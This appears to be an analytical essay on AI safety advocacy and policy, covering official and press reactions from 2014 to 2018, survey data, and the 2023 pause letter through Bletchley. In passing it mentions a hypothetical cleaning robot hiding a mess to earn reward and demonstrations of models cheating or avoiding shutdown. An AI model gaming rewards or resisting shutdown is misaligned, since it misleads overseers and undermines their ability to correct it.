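One commenter on the LessWrong post about the community's unpreparedness rejected its premise and thought public communication since ChatGPT had gone well. In the commenter's view, top researchers and AI companies took extinction risk seriously, newspapers were often sympathetic, polls showed a receptive public, and Britain was spending millions on safety research. All this had happened soon after the Bankman-Fried scandal, and the commenter thought it was "obviously" the result of twenty years of groundwork.

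Another commenter had spent a year and a half in Washington, where they got to know ten to twenty people working on AI policy fairly well and met about a hundred more. Most had started before 2022 and held ordinary jobs in government or think tanks. The commenter credited this group with direct policy successes in limiting China's access to AI chips.

A former member of the Future of Humanity Institute said that more outreach would have taken staff away from other important work. The institute had begun designing a way to test public messages about extinction risk, but the project stalled for lack of people. Dozens of topics deserved their own organization but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. A senior colleague, Toby Ord, was writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. The former member said that the book later influenced people at the United Nations, and that taking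 Ord off it to run a communications project would have been a mistake.

This argument is convincing about the staff the institute had, but it doesn't explain why funders couldn't have hired other people. Running a press office didn't require a philosopher. It is also hard to separate any effect of the groundwork from the effect of ChatGPT, which would have made AI a public issue whatever the community had done. The argument also assumes a fairly modest idea of success. The commenter who rejected the premise granted that the results looked like utter failure to anyone who thinks survival depends on strict international treaties.

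One commenter who generally defended the community had chosen to advise people making important decisions rather than address the public, and thought the choice had worked out well. But the commenter had expected the community's requests to grow gradually as more people came around. Had they known how suddenly things would change, they would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance.

Restraint also kept the community on good terms with AI companies, but Ngo thinks the community gave up too much for that. He recently reread an old post about the community's reluctance to challenge those in power and was horrified to find that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. Before ChatGPT, he says, the community hardly discussed whether to criticize the companies.

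### Binding rules too soon after ChatGPT

Leicht's essay for Tech Policy Press covers what happened once restraint ended. By December 2024, California's SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm, had failed, and Biden's executive order was in danger. The EU had passed its AI Act, but supporters had used up a lot of political goodwill on it. Leicht doubted that two years of campaigning had done much to raise the chance of a comprehensive safety law by 2028.

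Leicht argues that it is hard to win support for rules against future dangers, because companies face the paperwork at once while nobody's life gets noticeably better for years. Pushing for them also forced advocates into awkward alliances. In Brussels they mainly wanted duties on general-purpose AI, but to save those they had to defend the whole AI Act alongside groups whose other demands industry and the right disliked. In California they had the backing of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members had their own reasons to slow AI down. When a proposal suited the leading AI companies, critics called it regulatory capture. The fights also gave opponents a reason to organize.

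Leicht thinks advocates should have concentrated on the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that Britain and the United States set up in 2023 to test advanced models. The institutes met much less resistance than regulation did. With secure funding and a firm legal basis, they could have built expertise and a reputation, and their advice would have been influential at the next opportunity to make policy.

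A weakness in this plan is that the American institute was already in political danger when Leicht wrote. Leicht blames this on its association with the more contentious executive order, perhaps rightly. But in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht concedes that the political mood had turned against Democrats and regulating technology, which was hardly the fault of safety advocates. A more patient strategy would have faced the same change of mood.

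Leicht says the argument holds only if risks grow fairly smoothly, without sudden jumps that rule out any big warning first. Someone who thought the period after ChatGPT was the only chance to get rules should conclude instead that advocates ought to have gone "more all in". So the advice depends on a forecast about AI that people in the community disagree about sharply. There have been warnings since, but the head of CeSIA says in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that they left officials worried about the wrong risks.

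The plan also needs a second policy window, and official interest can fade quickly. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* cites the summit series that began in Britain in November 2023 as the "AI Safety Summit". By early 2025 it had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Advocates who had saved their political capital for 2025 would have had few chances to use it.

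Leicht hasn't become any keener on mass campaigning, and has since published essays in *Threading the Needle* titled "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement" and "A Moving Target", the second on why the world may not be ready to regulate AI comprehensively. But in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected another window to open in the United States after the 2026 midterm elections. The elections were in November, so it is too early to tell whether the forecast was right.

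## How the press and officials received warnings before 2022

Critics of restraint assume that somebody in power would have listened to an earlier campaign. Nobody ran one, so the assumption can't be tested directly. But a few famous people warned the public about advanced AI between 2014 and 2017, and several governments took advice on AI in those years and published their conclusions. The reactions of the press and officials give some idea of how they would have responded to a campaign.

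### The Luddite Award

The warnings most people heard came from celebrities. In April 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Tegmark and two other scientists, wrote in the Huffington Post that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". Musk compared work on AI to "summoning the demon".

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave AI "alarmists" its annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. They won 27% of the vote in a month-long public poll on ten nominees chosen by ITIF (2016). The other nominees included Wyoming, which had outlawed citizen science, states that ban red light cameras, and campaigners for a ban on "killer robots".

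The vote was on ITIF's own list, so it is weak evidence of public opinion. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk. He objected to doomsday talk because it "spooks policymakers and the public" and so erodes support for research. His concern suggests that he did not expect officials to ignore such talk.

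The award also drew criticism. In WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (2016), a commentator found it odd to treat a man whose company was learning to reuse rockets as an enemy of progress. In *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a blogger for the computing society magazine ACM Ubiquity called the whole exercise "dumb". A few articles can't show how the press in general treated warnings about AI, but they do show that a public figure could give one and find defenders.

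### Musk's appeal to the governors

On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* that he asked for swift and decisive government intervention. Accounts of the mood differ. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* described Brian Sandoval of Nevada as grinning when he asked Musk whether robots would take everyone's jobs. John Hickenlooper of Colorado remembered a room so quiet "you could have heard a pin drop".

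Three days later, Hickenlooper, then a sitting governor, gave an interview for NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He had thought about Musk's warning more than about anything else at the meeting. He also repeated Musk's argument for acting early, which was that AI would move fast and that once governments start regulating something, "everyone's got a self-interest", so a rule means taking something away from people who already have it. This is very close to the critics' claim that policy is easiest to influence before opponents organize. He suggested that several governors from both parties work through possible solutions together. An advocacy group with a draft proposal could have called his office the next morning, but the AI safety community employed very few people to do this.

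Doug Ducey of Arizona was less impressed, and told Musk he was surprised by the suggestion "to bring regulations before we know exactly what we're dealing with." Ducey had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, so he might have said this about any new rule. But GiveWell and MIRI had given much the same reason for not regulating AI. The Nevada Independent reported that when Ducey asked what governors should do, Musk told them to start by finding out what was going on in the field, and said they would then be "extremely scared". This was sensible advice, but it didn't include a specific measure that a willing governor could enact.

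Experts were mostly unsympathetic. For Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, five people commented on the speech:

- Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, called Musk's "obsession" a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. He thought AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming."
- Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called the remarks alarmist. He had surveyed 300 leading researchers, and most expected human-level machines to take at least another 50 years.
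- Martin Ford, who writes about automation, thought the fear legitimate but probably 30 to 50 years early. He didn't want the United States to fall behind China.
- Raja Chatila, who chaired an AI ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, saw a greater immediate risk in putting economic growth ahead of society and the environment.
- Fei-Fei Li, who ran Stanford's AI lab, asked for a wider range of people in the field and didn't address the threat.

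LeCun, by then head of AI at Facebook, told NPR that the desire to dominate goes with testosterone rather than intelligence, and that AI systems won't have testosterone. Fortune (2017) reported that his boss, Mark Zuckerberg, also criticized Musk's remarks. Facebook had a commercial interest in the matter, but Walsh and Chatila had no obvious one.

Walsh wanted governments to start regulating AI at once, but to focus on what he called "the stupid AI we have today": biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, threats to privacy and the distortion of political debate. He might have helped advocates who asked for rules on existing systems, but they would have had to argue with him first if they had based their request on superintelligence.

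### What people told the White House in 2016

The Obama administration had received a similar range of opinion a year earlier, in response to its request for comments. MIRI selected responses that dealt with safety and the long term. Its selection therefore overstates how much the 161 respondents cared about either, but it shows who objected and why.

Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can acquire a will and a consciousness of their own, which he thought misunderstood what AI is. But Soares of MIRI, answering the same request, had explained that researchers were worried that a system might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals weren't quite what its designers had intended. Such a system wouldn't need to be conscious, so Day's objection applied only to the version of the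 argument popular in films.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs. He thought officials shouldn't describe a speculative risk as if it were known. But he approvingly quoted the Future of Life Institute on the need to speed up safety research rather than slow down the technology. Sven Koenig, on behalf of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, blamed the media for featuring "celebrity non-experts".

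In his submission for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific body, Smith asked the government not to curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". But he also called research on making AI safer urgent and wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. He would therefore have opposed a campaign about superintelligence, but might well have supported one for safety funding.

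Some companies were more receptive than the scientists. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research on systems that learn what their users value. Respondents from Google and its sister lab X recommended *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere on how machines can go wrong in practice, such as a cleaning robot that covers up a mess to earn its reward. Manuel Beltran of Boeing was blunter than the safety groups, writing that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences."

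### What the White House concluded

The administration answered on 12 October 2016 with the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In the cover letter, two of Obama's senior advisers called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI (its term for AGI) was at least decades away. It noted that the fear of superintelligent machines escaping human control, and even causing extinction, was an old science fiction theme that some industry leaders had recently taken up. It judged that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy."

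The council argued, with some reason, that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund research on longer-term problems in either case, and so didn't need to decide who was right.

This works well for research and computer security, but not for measures that are worthwhile only if the fears are justified, such as limits on training very capable systems. It also ignores how long laws take. If Green-Lowe is right that a law needs years of campaigning and rule-writing before it has any effect, a government should decide what to start today based on what it expects several years from now.

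The forecast was also firmer than the evidence behind it. The National Science and Technology Council cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. It also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, four years after the end of the period in which the cover letter called it very unlikely. In a footnote, the council acknowledged that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

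It did want some warning, though. Officials had asked researchers what would show that general AI was getting closer, and they got three kinds of answer:

- A single system handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks, as a robot would if it could do all the housework.
- One method does work that used to need several different ones.
- Researchers solve a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. A model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian.

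ChatGPT arguably met the second and third of these milestones six years later. The council recommended that a subcommittee drawn from across the government keep a list of such milestones and report regularly to senior officials. It also wanted the government to watch progress abroad, and companies to tell officials when they expected to reach a milestone soon, which was a voluntary and much vaguer version of the reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order. The council foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive and monitoring harder. But its recommendations weren't binding, and the administration that received them had three months left in office.

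A companion research plan went further. In it NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", rewriting their own software in substantial ways. It called for research on four things:

- systems that check their own behavior against their designers' original goals;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
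- ways for a system to infer what its users value;
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself.

Bostrom had put the third of these on his own list of research topics for the White House, and the planners cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk. This is the clearest case in the United States of officials adopting the community's ideas, but it takes up only one paragraph, and elsewhere the plan encouraged research towards general AI. The plan "received less press" than the main report, according to CRA (2016), the association of computing research departments.

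Press coverage of the main report wasn't much help either. In *White House*, a PCMag article that Fox News also carried, Mlot (2016) summed up the report with a headline that ended "don't worry about killer robots". Mlot quoted the 20-year forecast as a sign that there was no pressing need to act on the plans. The council hadn't said that, and most of its recommendations concerned AI already in use or close to it.

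Obama took much the same position as the council. In an interview with Wired that autumn, quoted in Futurism's *Obama*, he said his directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world." He wanted the team to worry about hostile governments and groups using AI to break into computer systems. He added that most people were thinking about their jobs, not the singularity. When the interviewer asked about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, MIRI reports, Obama mentioned having talked to people like Musk and saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. He thought those benchmarks might give three to five decades' notice, enough for today's children or grandchildren to work out what to do. The argument had therefore reached the president by 2016, but the notice he expected gave him a considered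 reason to leave the problem to others.

MIRI called the White House report "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI reasonable, even though the report advised that the group's central concern should hardly affect policy. This reaction makes more sense given that MIRI had requested technical research and no broad regulation, and the government had more or less agreed.

Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was much less satisfied. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) suspected that officials had knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming people. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and the government to detect and analyze powerful AI systems much as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. His essay was short and left the details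 open. Still, Hibbard was asking for much more than MIRI was within seven weeks of the report, and for reasons that MIRI's staff would have recognized.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on the same day as the White House report. The committee had begun its inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It quoted Hawking's warning without mockery, and quoted Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute on several subjects. It also treated his institute and a similar one in Cambridge as examples of Britain's intellectual leadership.

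Those two institutes, with the Future of Life Institute and a fourth group, had asked for a "Warnock-style" commission. Baroness Warnock's early-1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF eventually led to a law licensing fertility clinics, so the request was less timid than it may sound. The standing commission that the MPs recommended would have proposed principles, advised the government and encouraged public debate. The innovation charity Nesta had also argued for a commission, so the community can claim only part of the credit for the recommendation.

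The MPs thought it was "too soon" for rules covering the whole sector. The trade association techUK had warned them that over-regulation could stifle innovation, and a robotics researcher had said much the same about driverless cars. The MPs' list of issues for continuing scrutiny included bias, privacy, accountability and safety, but not extinction. When the government replied in January 2017, the Royal Society (2017) welcomed its "signal" that it would draw on expertise in deciding how to regulate AI, though this was much less than setting up a commission with staff.

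A House of Lords committee was less receptive to such warnings in April 2018. Its members had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". An unexpected objection came from The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank that promotes entrepreneurship. In its *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a writer complained about what the Lords had left out and asked sarcastically what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines.

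Expert panels elsewhere took a similar position to the Lords. In 2016 a Stanford panel, which wrote the first study in a planned hundred-year series on AI, found no reason to see AI as an imminent threat to humanity. An EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines dealt mostly with systems already in use or close to it.

The British government went furthest. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021, published fourteen months before ChatGPT, said that it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals don't match people's. In December 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, said that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By then the government also had an AI Security Institute, which it had lacked in 2021, to gather evidence on the risks.

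### Ridicule, deferral and uptake

The clearer cases divide roughly as follows. "Took it up" means people proposed acting on the long-term risk or the groups' requests, whether or not they later did so.

| | Officials | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Mocked or dismissed it | None | ITIF, Chamber of Commerce, Niskanen Center, ACM's AI group, LeCun, Etzioni (6) |
| Put it off | Obama, White House report, Ducey, Lords committee, EU expert group (5) | AAAI, Stanford panel, Walsh, Ford, Chatila (5) |
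| Took it up, at least in part | Federal research plan, Commons committee, Hickenlooper, Britain's 2021 strategy (4) | OpenAI and Google respondents (2) |

The White House and Commons reports could each go in the second or third row, because both put off rules and recommended something milder. The totals can't show how common each reaction was, because they depend on who happened to leave a record. MIRI chose which submissions to reprint, and a magazine chose which experts to call.

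Even so, the ridicule came from lobby groups, think tanks and scientists, while the officials were polite. People who feared that politicians would laugh at them seem to have been wrong about how these politicians would respond, at least in public. Being polite committed the officials to little, however, and nothing in the table's bottom row required a company to do anything.

All of these people were reacting to a speech, an article or a written submission, not to campaigners who came back every month with a draft bill and new allies. A sustained campaign like that might have turned Hickenlooper's interest into a working group of governors. It might also have led the Chamber of Commerce, which dismissed rogue AI in a few sentences in 2016, to spend heavily on fighting a bill. The evidence from these years fits either outcome.

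It seems fairly clear that officials took their view of AGI from AI researchers, and most of the researchers they heard from thought it was decades away. Advocates would have had to win over those researchers or persuade politicians to overrule them. This supports the defenders of restraint, who wanted to build standing among AI scientists first, but it doesn't explain why the community asked for so little in the meantime. In 2016 both the White House and the Commons committee recommended much of what these groups had requested, so nobody learned what either would have refused.

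## What changed after ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023 the community took its worries to the public, and many officials listened. Critics of restraint infer that people had been ready to listen for years and nobody had asked them. Defenders answer that only visible progress in AI could have made people listen, so an earlier campaign would have achieved little. Surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release help test these explanations, but only partly, because people can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without caring enough to do anything about it.

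### What Americans thought in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), from the Future of Humanity Institute, is probably the most useful early survey. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the report in June 2018. One question asked whether AI, robots or both "require careful management", a wording taken from a 2017 EU survey. In the United States 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, compared with 88% who had agreed in the EU.

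The statement is weak evidence of a mandate for regulation, because people would probably say the same about dangerous tools such as chainsaws. It also doesn't mention any particular rule or its downsides.

People were split on more pointed questions. Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Of the respondents, 12% thought it would be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction, another 22% thought it would be bad on balance, and 26% expected it to be good or extremely good. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that it would arrive by 2028. Two years earlier, the White House had called something similar very unlikely within 20 years. Ordinary Americans therefore needed less persuading about timing than the government's advisers did, which is good evidence for the critics.

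It's less clear that respondents and researchers had the same technology in mind. In the full results, in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, 64% of those asked thought that sociable robots use AI, but only 36% thought that Google Search does and 28% that Netflix or Amazon recommendations do. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed surveys from around the world and found that people tended to think of AI as humanlike and futuristic, perhaps because they had learned much of what they knew about it from films and television.

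Before any questions about AI policy, the 2018 survey asked each person to consider five global risks drawn from a list of 15. Of the 573 people whose five included "harmful consequences of artificial intelligence", 35% thought the impact would be severe or catastrophic. That was the lowest figure for any of the 15, just under synthetic biology at 37% and far below weapons of mass destruction at 69%. Only 28% thought serious harm from AI was at least 60% likely within ten years. Only 35% said the same about a massive spread of infectious disease, less than two years before Covid, so the public's ranking is a poor guide to real danger. It is still a fair guide to what voters were likely to raise with their representatives.

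Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether short messages could change people's views. Some respondents read about AI's threat to humanity before answering questions about military AI and cooperation with China. The message didn't change their policy preferences. A different message, about the dangers of an arms race with China, slightly reduced support for military spending on AI. These results are only modest evidence against the idea that the public just needed to hear the argument, since one short text in an online survey is a weak substitute for years of organizing and the questions weren't about regulating companies.

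People got angry about software before ChatGPT. Zhang describes how hundreds of British students protested in 2020 against an algorithm that had predicted their exam grades and treated poorer students unfairly. Officials threw out the grades. But those students were protesting a harm they had already suffered, and nobody in 2020 could point to a person whom a superintelligence had hurt.

### Rising concern after 2022

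Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question: whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, a couple of weeks after ChatGPT came out. It had risen to 52% by August 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Public Opinion*, a compilation of surveys, also gives 37% for 2021 and puts concern at 50% in 2025.

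This is the best survey evidence for the defenders of early restraint. Concern hardly moved for a year, then jumped 14 points in about eight months. But 37% of American adults is more than 90 million people, and a campaign needs only a small fraction of them to join. Those eight months also included GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation from Google and the statement on extinction, so the jump doesn't show which of these events worried people.

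Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI sides with the critics. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she said that the institute would never have published the pause letter if it had followed the community's advice, and that "the public was ready to hear it". She cited polls taken soon after the letter as evidence.

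Polls found public support for a pause on AI research but limited worry about AI. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the community, surveyed 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023. About half supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research, and about a quarter opposed it, but roughly seven in ten said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Worry then grew, yet in Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey of early 2025, 37% still worried "only a little bit" and 19% "not at all". Longterm Wiki records a similar gap, with 69% supporting a pause but only 12% mentioning existential risk unprompted.

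So the public was ready to agree in 2023, as it had been in 2018, but most people weren't very worried in either year.

Public opinion of AI has since become more negative. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose by 11 points in under a year. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that more Americans called AI a bad thing than a good one. The level of concern depends heavily on the wording of the question, though. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reported concern at just 33%, up from 30% the year before.

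AI took longer to rise among the public's concerns. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), a paper written partly by Seismic staff, reports that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later GZERO Media (2026) described a 15-country poll by the firm Public First in which AI ranked above immigration and energy security. The two polls covered different countries and asked different questions, so the apparent rise may partly reflect those differences.

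| Date | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 2,000 US adults | Do AI and/or robots require careful management? | 82% agree, 6% disagree |
| June 2018 | 573 of those adults | How large would the impact of harmful AI be? | 35% severe or catastrophic |
| April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Support for a pause on some AI research | About half in favor, a quarter against |
| Early 2025 | About 5,600 US adults | How much do you worry about AI? | 56% only a little or not at all |
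| April 2025 | Americans (Quinnipiac University Poll) | More harm or more good in daily life? | 44% harm, 38% good |
| June 2025 | About 10,000 people, five countries | Which problems matter most? | AI low on the list |
| August 2025 | Americans (Civiqs) | Is AI a good or a bad thing? | 44% bad, 35% good |
| March 2026 | Americans (Quinnipiac University Poll) | More harm or more good in daily life? | 55% harm, 34% good |
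| June 2026 | Over 18,000 people, 15 countries | Top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third include AI |

Extinction seems to be an especially hard subject for a mass campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents repeatedly chose, from sets of four, the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. This method only ranks messages against one another, so messages about existential risk might still move some people. It also measures what people say they would do rather than what they do. But the result fits the 2018 experiment and suggests that early campaigners would have struggled to rouse the public about extinction, the danger that worried them most.

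### From the pause letter to Bletchley

Officials changed their tone faster than voters did. In a letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought the institute had asked for too little, and wrote in *Time* that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a superhuman AI under present conditions.

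On 30 March a Fox News reporter read that prediction aloud at a White House briefing and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that it didn't sound good. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre joked about the reporter's delivery, then said the government was working on AI's risks and opportunities. In 2016 officials had been polite about such warnings, and the mockery had come from other people. The reaction at the briefing gave people who feared ridicule some grounds for that fear, even four months after ChatGPT's release.

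The Senate hearing on 16 May was friendlier but showed how unfamiliar the argument about existential risk still was. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that a government agency license the most capable models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded about jobs, and another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had to point out that unemployment probably wasn't Altman's worst fear.

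Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. When a reporter raised the subject at the White House this time, Jean-Pierre answered soberly and spoke about the need to reduce AI's risks. In July Bengio and Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher, told Blumenthal's subcommittee directly about the danger of losing control of AI. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

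Britain then held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration mentioned problems of control but not extinction, and it imposed no obligations on companies. The signatories still took the danger far more seriously than the House of Lords committee had in 2018.

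### Fifty to seventy meetings in Congress

The most detailed account of what officials thought in private is *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Akash Wasil and a LessWrong user called hath. In early 2023, Wasil was working on governance at the Center for AI Safety. He asked 10 to 20 people in the field about meeting congressional staff, and the vast majority had never spoken to any. Most thought meeting staff sounded important but confusing. Several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person told him not to.

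He went anyway, with the Center's approval. After a mass email to staff who handled technology policy, he had about 50 to 70 meetings in May and June. He mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, who are fairly junior, and a few legislative directors.

Wasil had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Instead, staff thanked him for answering basic questions, such as what a large language model is. Some told him they were already worried about something like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He acknowledges that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors, but a few also sent him drafts their offices were working on and introduced him to colleagues and, in two cases, to members of Congress.

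The meetings support the critics' claim that the community misjudged its audience, but they also show that the interest came with little commitment. Many staff who took extinction seriously were just glad someone else was working on it. About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Wasil counted roughly four people, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help a bill. He rarely made loss of control his main point, and later thought he should have emphasized it more. His reception is therefore weaker evidence of how staff viewed that argument than of how they viewed AI risk in general.

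Wasil himself didn't think this would have worked at just any time. He doubted he could have arranged so many meetings on any other subject, because AI was "very hot right now" and offices felt they knew little about it. Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023) gives some independent support, reporting that 28 congressional staff spent three days at an AI workshop as the August recess began. Nobody seems to have recorded a comparable round of meetings from 2017 or 2018, so there's no baseline. A few offices might have been sympathetic then too, and four useful allies would have been worth finding early.

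Many staffers asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation for his idea of licensing advanced AI. He had none, only a response of more than 20 pages to a government consultation and a one-page summary that he printed halfway through his series of meetings. He later helped draft a bill while the Center for AI Policy was starting up. The missing legislation is the clearest drawback of restraint in his account, and it supports Green-Lowe's complaint that nobody was turning ideas into bills.

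### Better models or better messengers

Some people who follow AI policy in Washington think opinion there shifted almost entirely because AI became more capable. On this view, open letters mattered little, because politicians who had watched a chatbot draft a speech didn't need one and the rest wouldn't read it. The history before 2022 fits this view well. Hinton, Bengio and Musk had all signed the 2015 letter, and Altman had already published the line that Blumenthal quoted. These warnings led to research money and a few paragraphs in government reports. Eight years later, some of the same people gave similar warnings and a summit followed.

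Their opponents reply that much of the change came from people brave enough to state the danger plainly. They also say that demonstrations of models cheating or avoiding shutdown persuade officials at least as well as rising test scores do. Part of their evidence comes from briefings of lawmakers since 2024, when AI was already famous, so it can't show what would have happened if it hadn't been.

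The press briefings are better evidence. GPT-4 was out before the laughter on 30 March, and no company released a clearly better model before the sober answer two months later, so better AI can't easily explain the difference. But the people giving the warning had changed. In March it came from the founder of a small research institute, and by the end of May it came from the heads of the leading AI companies and two of the world's most eminent AI researchers. The comparison isn't clean, because officials had also had two more months to learn about GPT-4, and Vice President Harris had met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May.

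Wasil, who helped draft the extinction statement, doubted its value at first because the pause letter already existed. He later guessed that contributing to that one sentence had more than 100 times the impact of many other things he did. He has an obvious reason to think well of it, but von der Leyen's speech shows that the wording reached the top of at least one government.

Events after 2023 also weaken the view that better models caused nearly all of the rise in concern about AI. Models improved enormously over the next two years, while Pew's measure of concern stayed at about 50%. Vance dismissed safety at the Paris summit, when far stronger models were available than at Bletchley. An official impressed by a new model may decide that the country needs more such models quickly, unless someone persuades that official to worry instead. The signatories seem to have done this in 2023.

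Most likely, ChatGPT and GPT-4 drew attention to AI, and the letters and their signatories influenced how officials responded. If so, the same letters in 2017 would probably not have led to a summit like the one at Bletchley Park. Earlier advocacy could still have produced draft laws and prepared people to make the case, and that would have mattered more than persuading the public in advance.

### Attention after 2023

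The attention was uneven. Trippenbach and colleagues examined Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the statement came out, though from a very low base, and the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide linked to a chatbot prompted far more of them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data is volatile, and people can support a law without searching for it.

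A more dramatic statistic, attributed to the Seismic Foundation, is poorly supported. It says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The foundation ran its survey once, in June 2025, so the 67% has to come from an earlier survey, and the two figures are comparable only if similar people were asked the same question both times. The press release for the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) doesn't list this fall among the key findings. The 67% in the release is the share of parents who would worry if their child formed a romantic relationship with an AI. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues cited the same report as evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. Until somebody produces the earlier survey and its wording, the reported fall isn't good evidence that concern declined.

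There is better evidence that worry about AI can ease temporarily. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults. An advocate who expected concern to keep growing after 2023 would have been wrong for two years by Gallup's measure, and one who gave up in 2025 would have quit before the 2026 reversal.

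## How AI ethics advocates filled the early policy space

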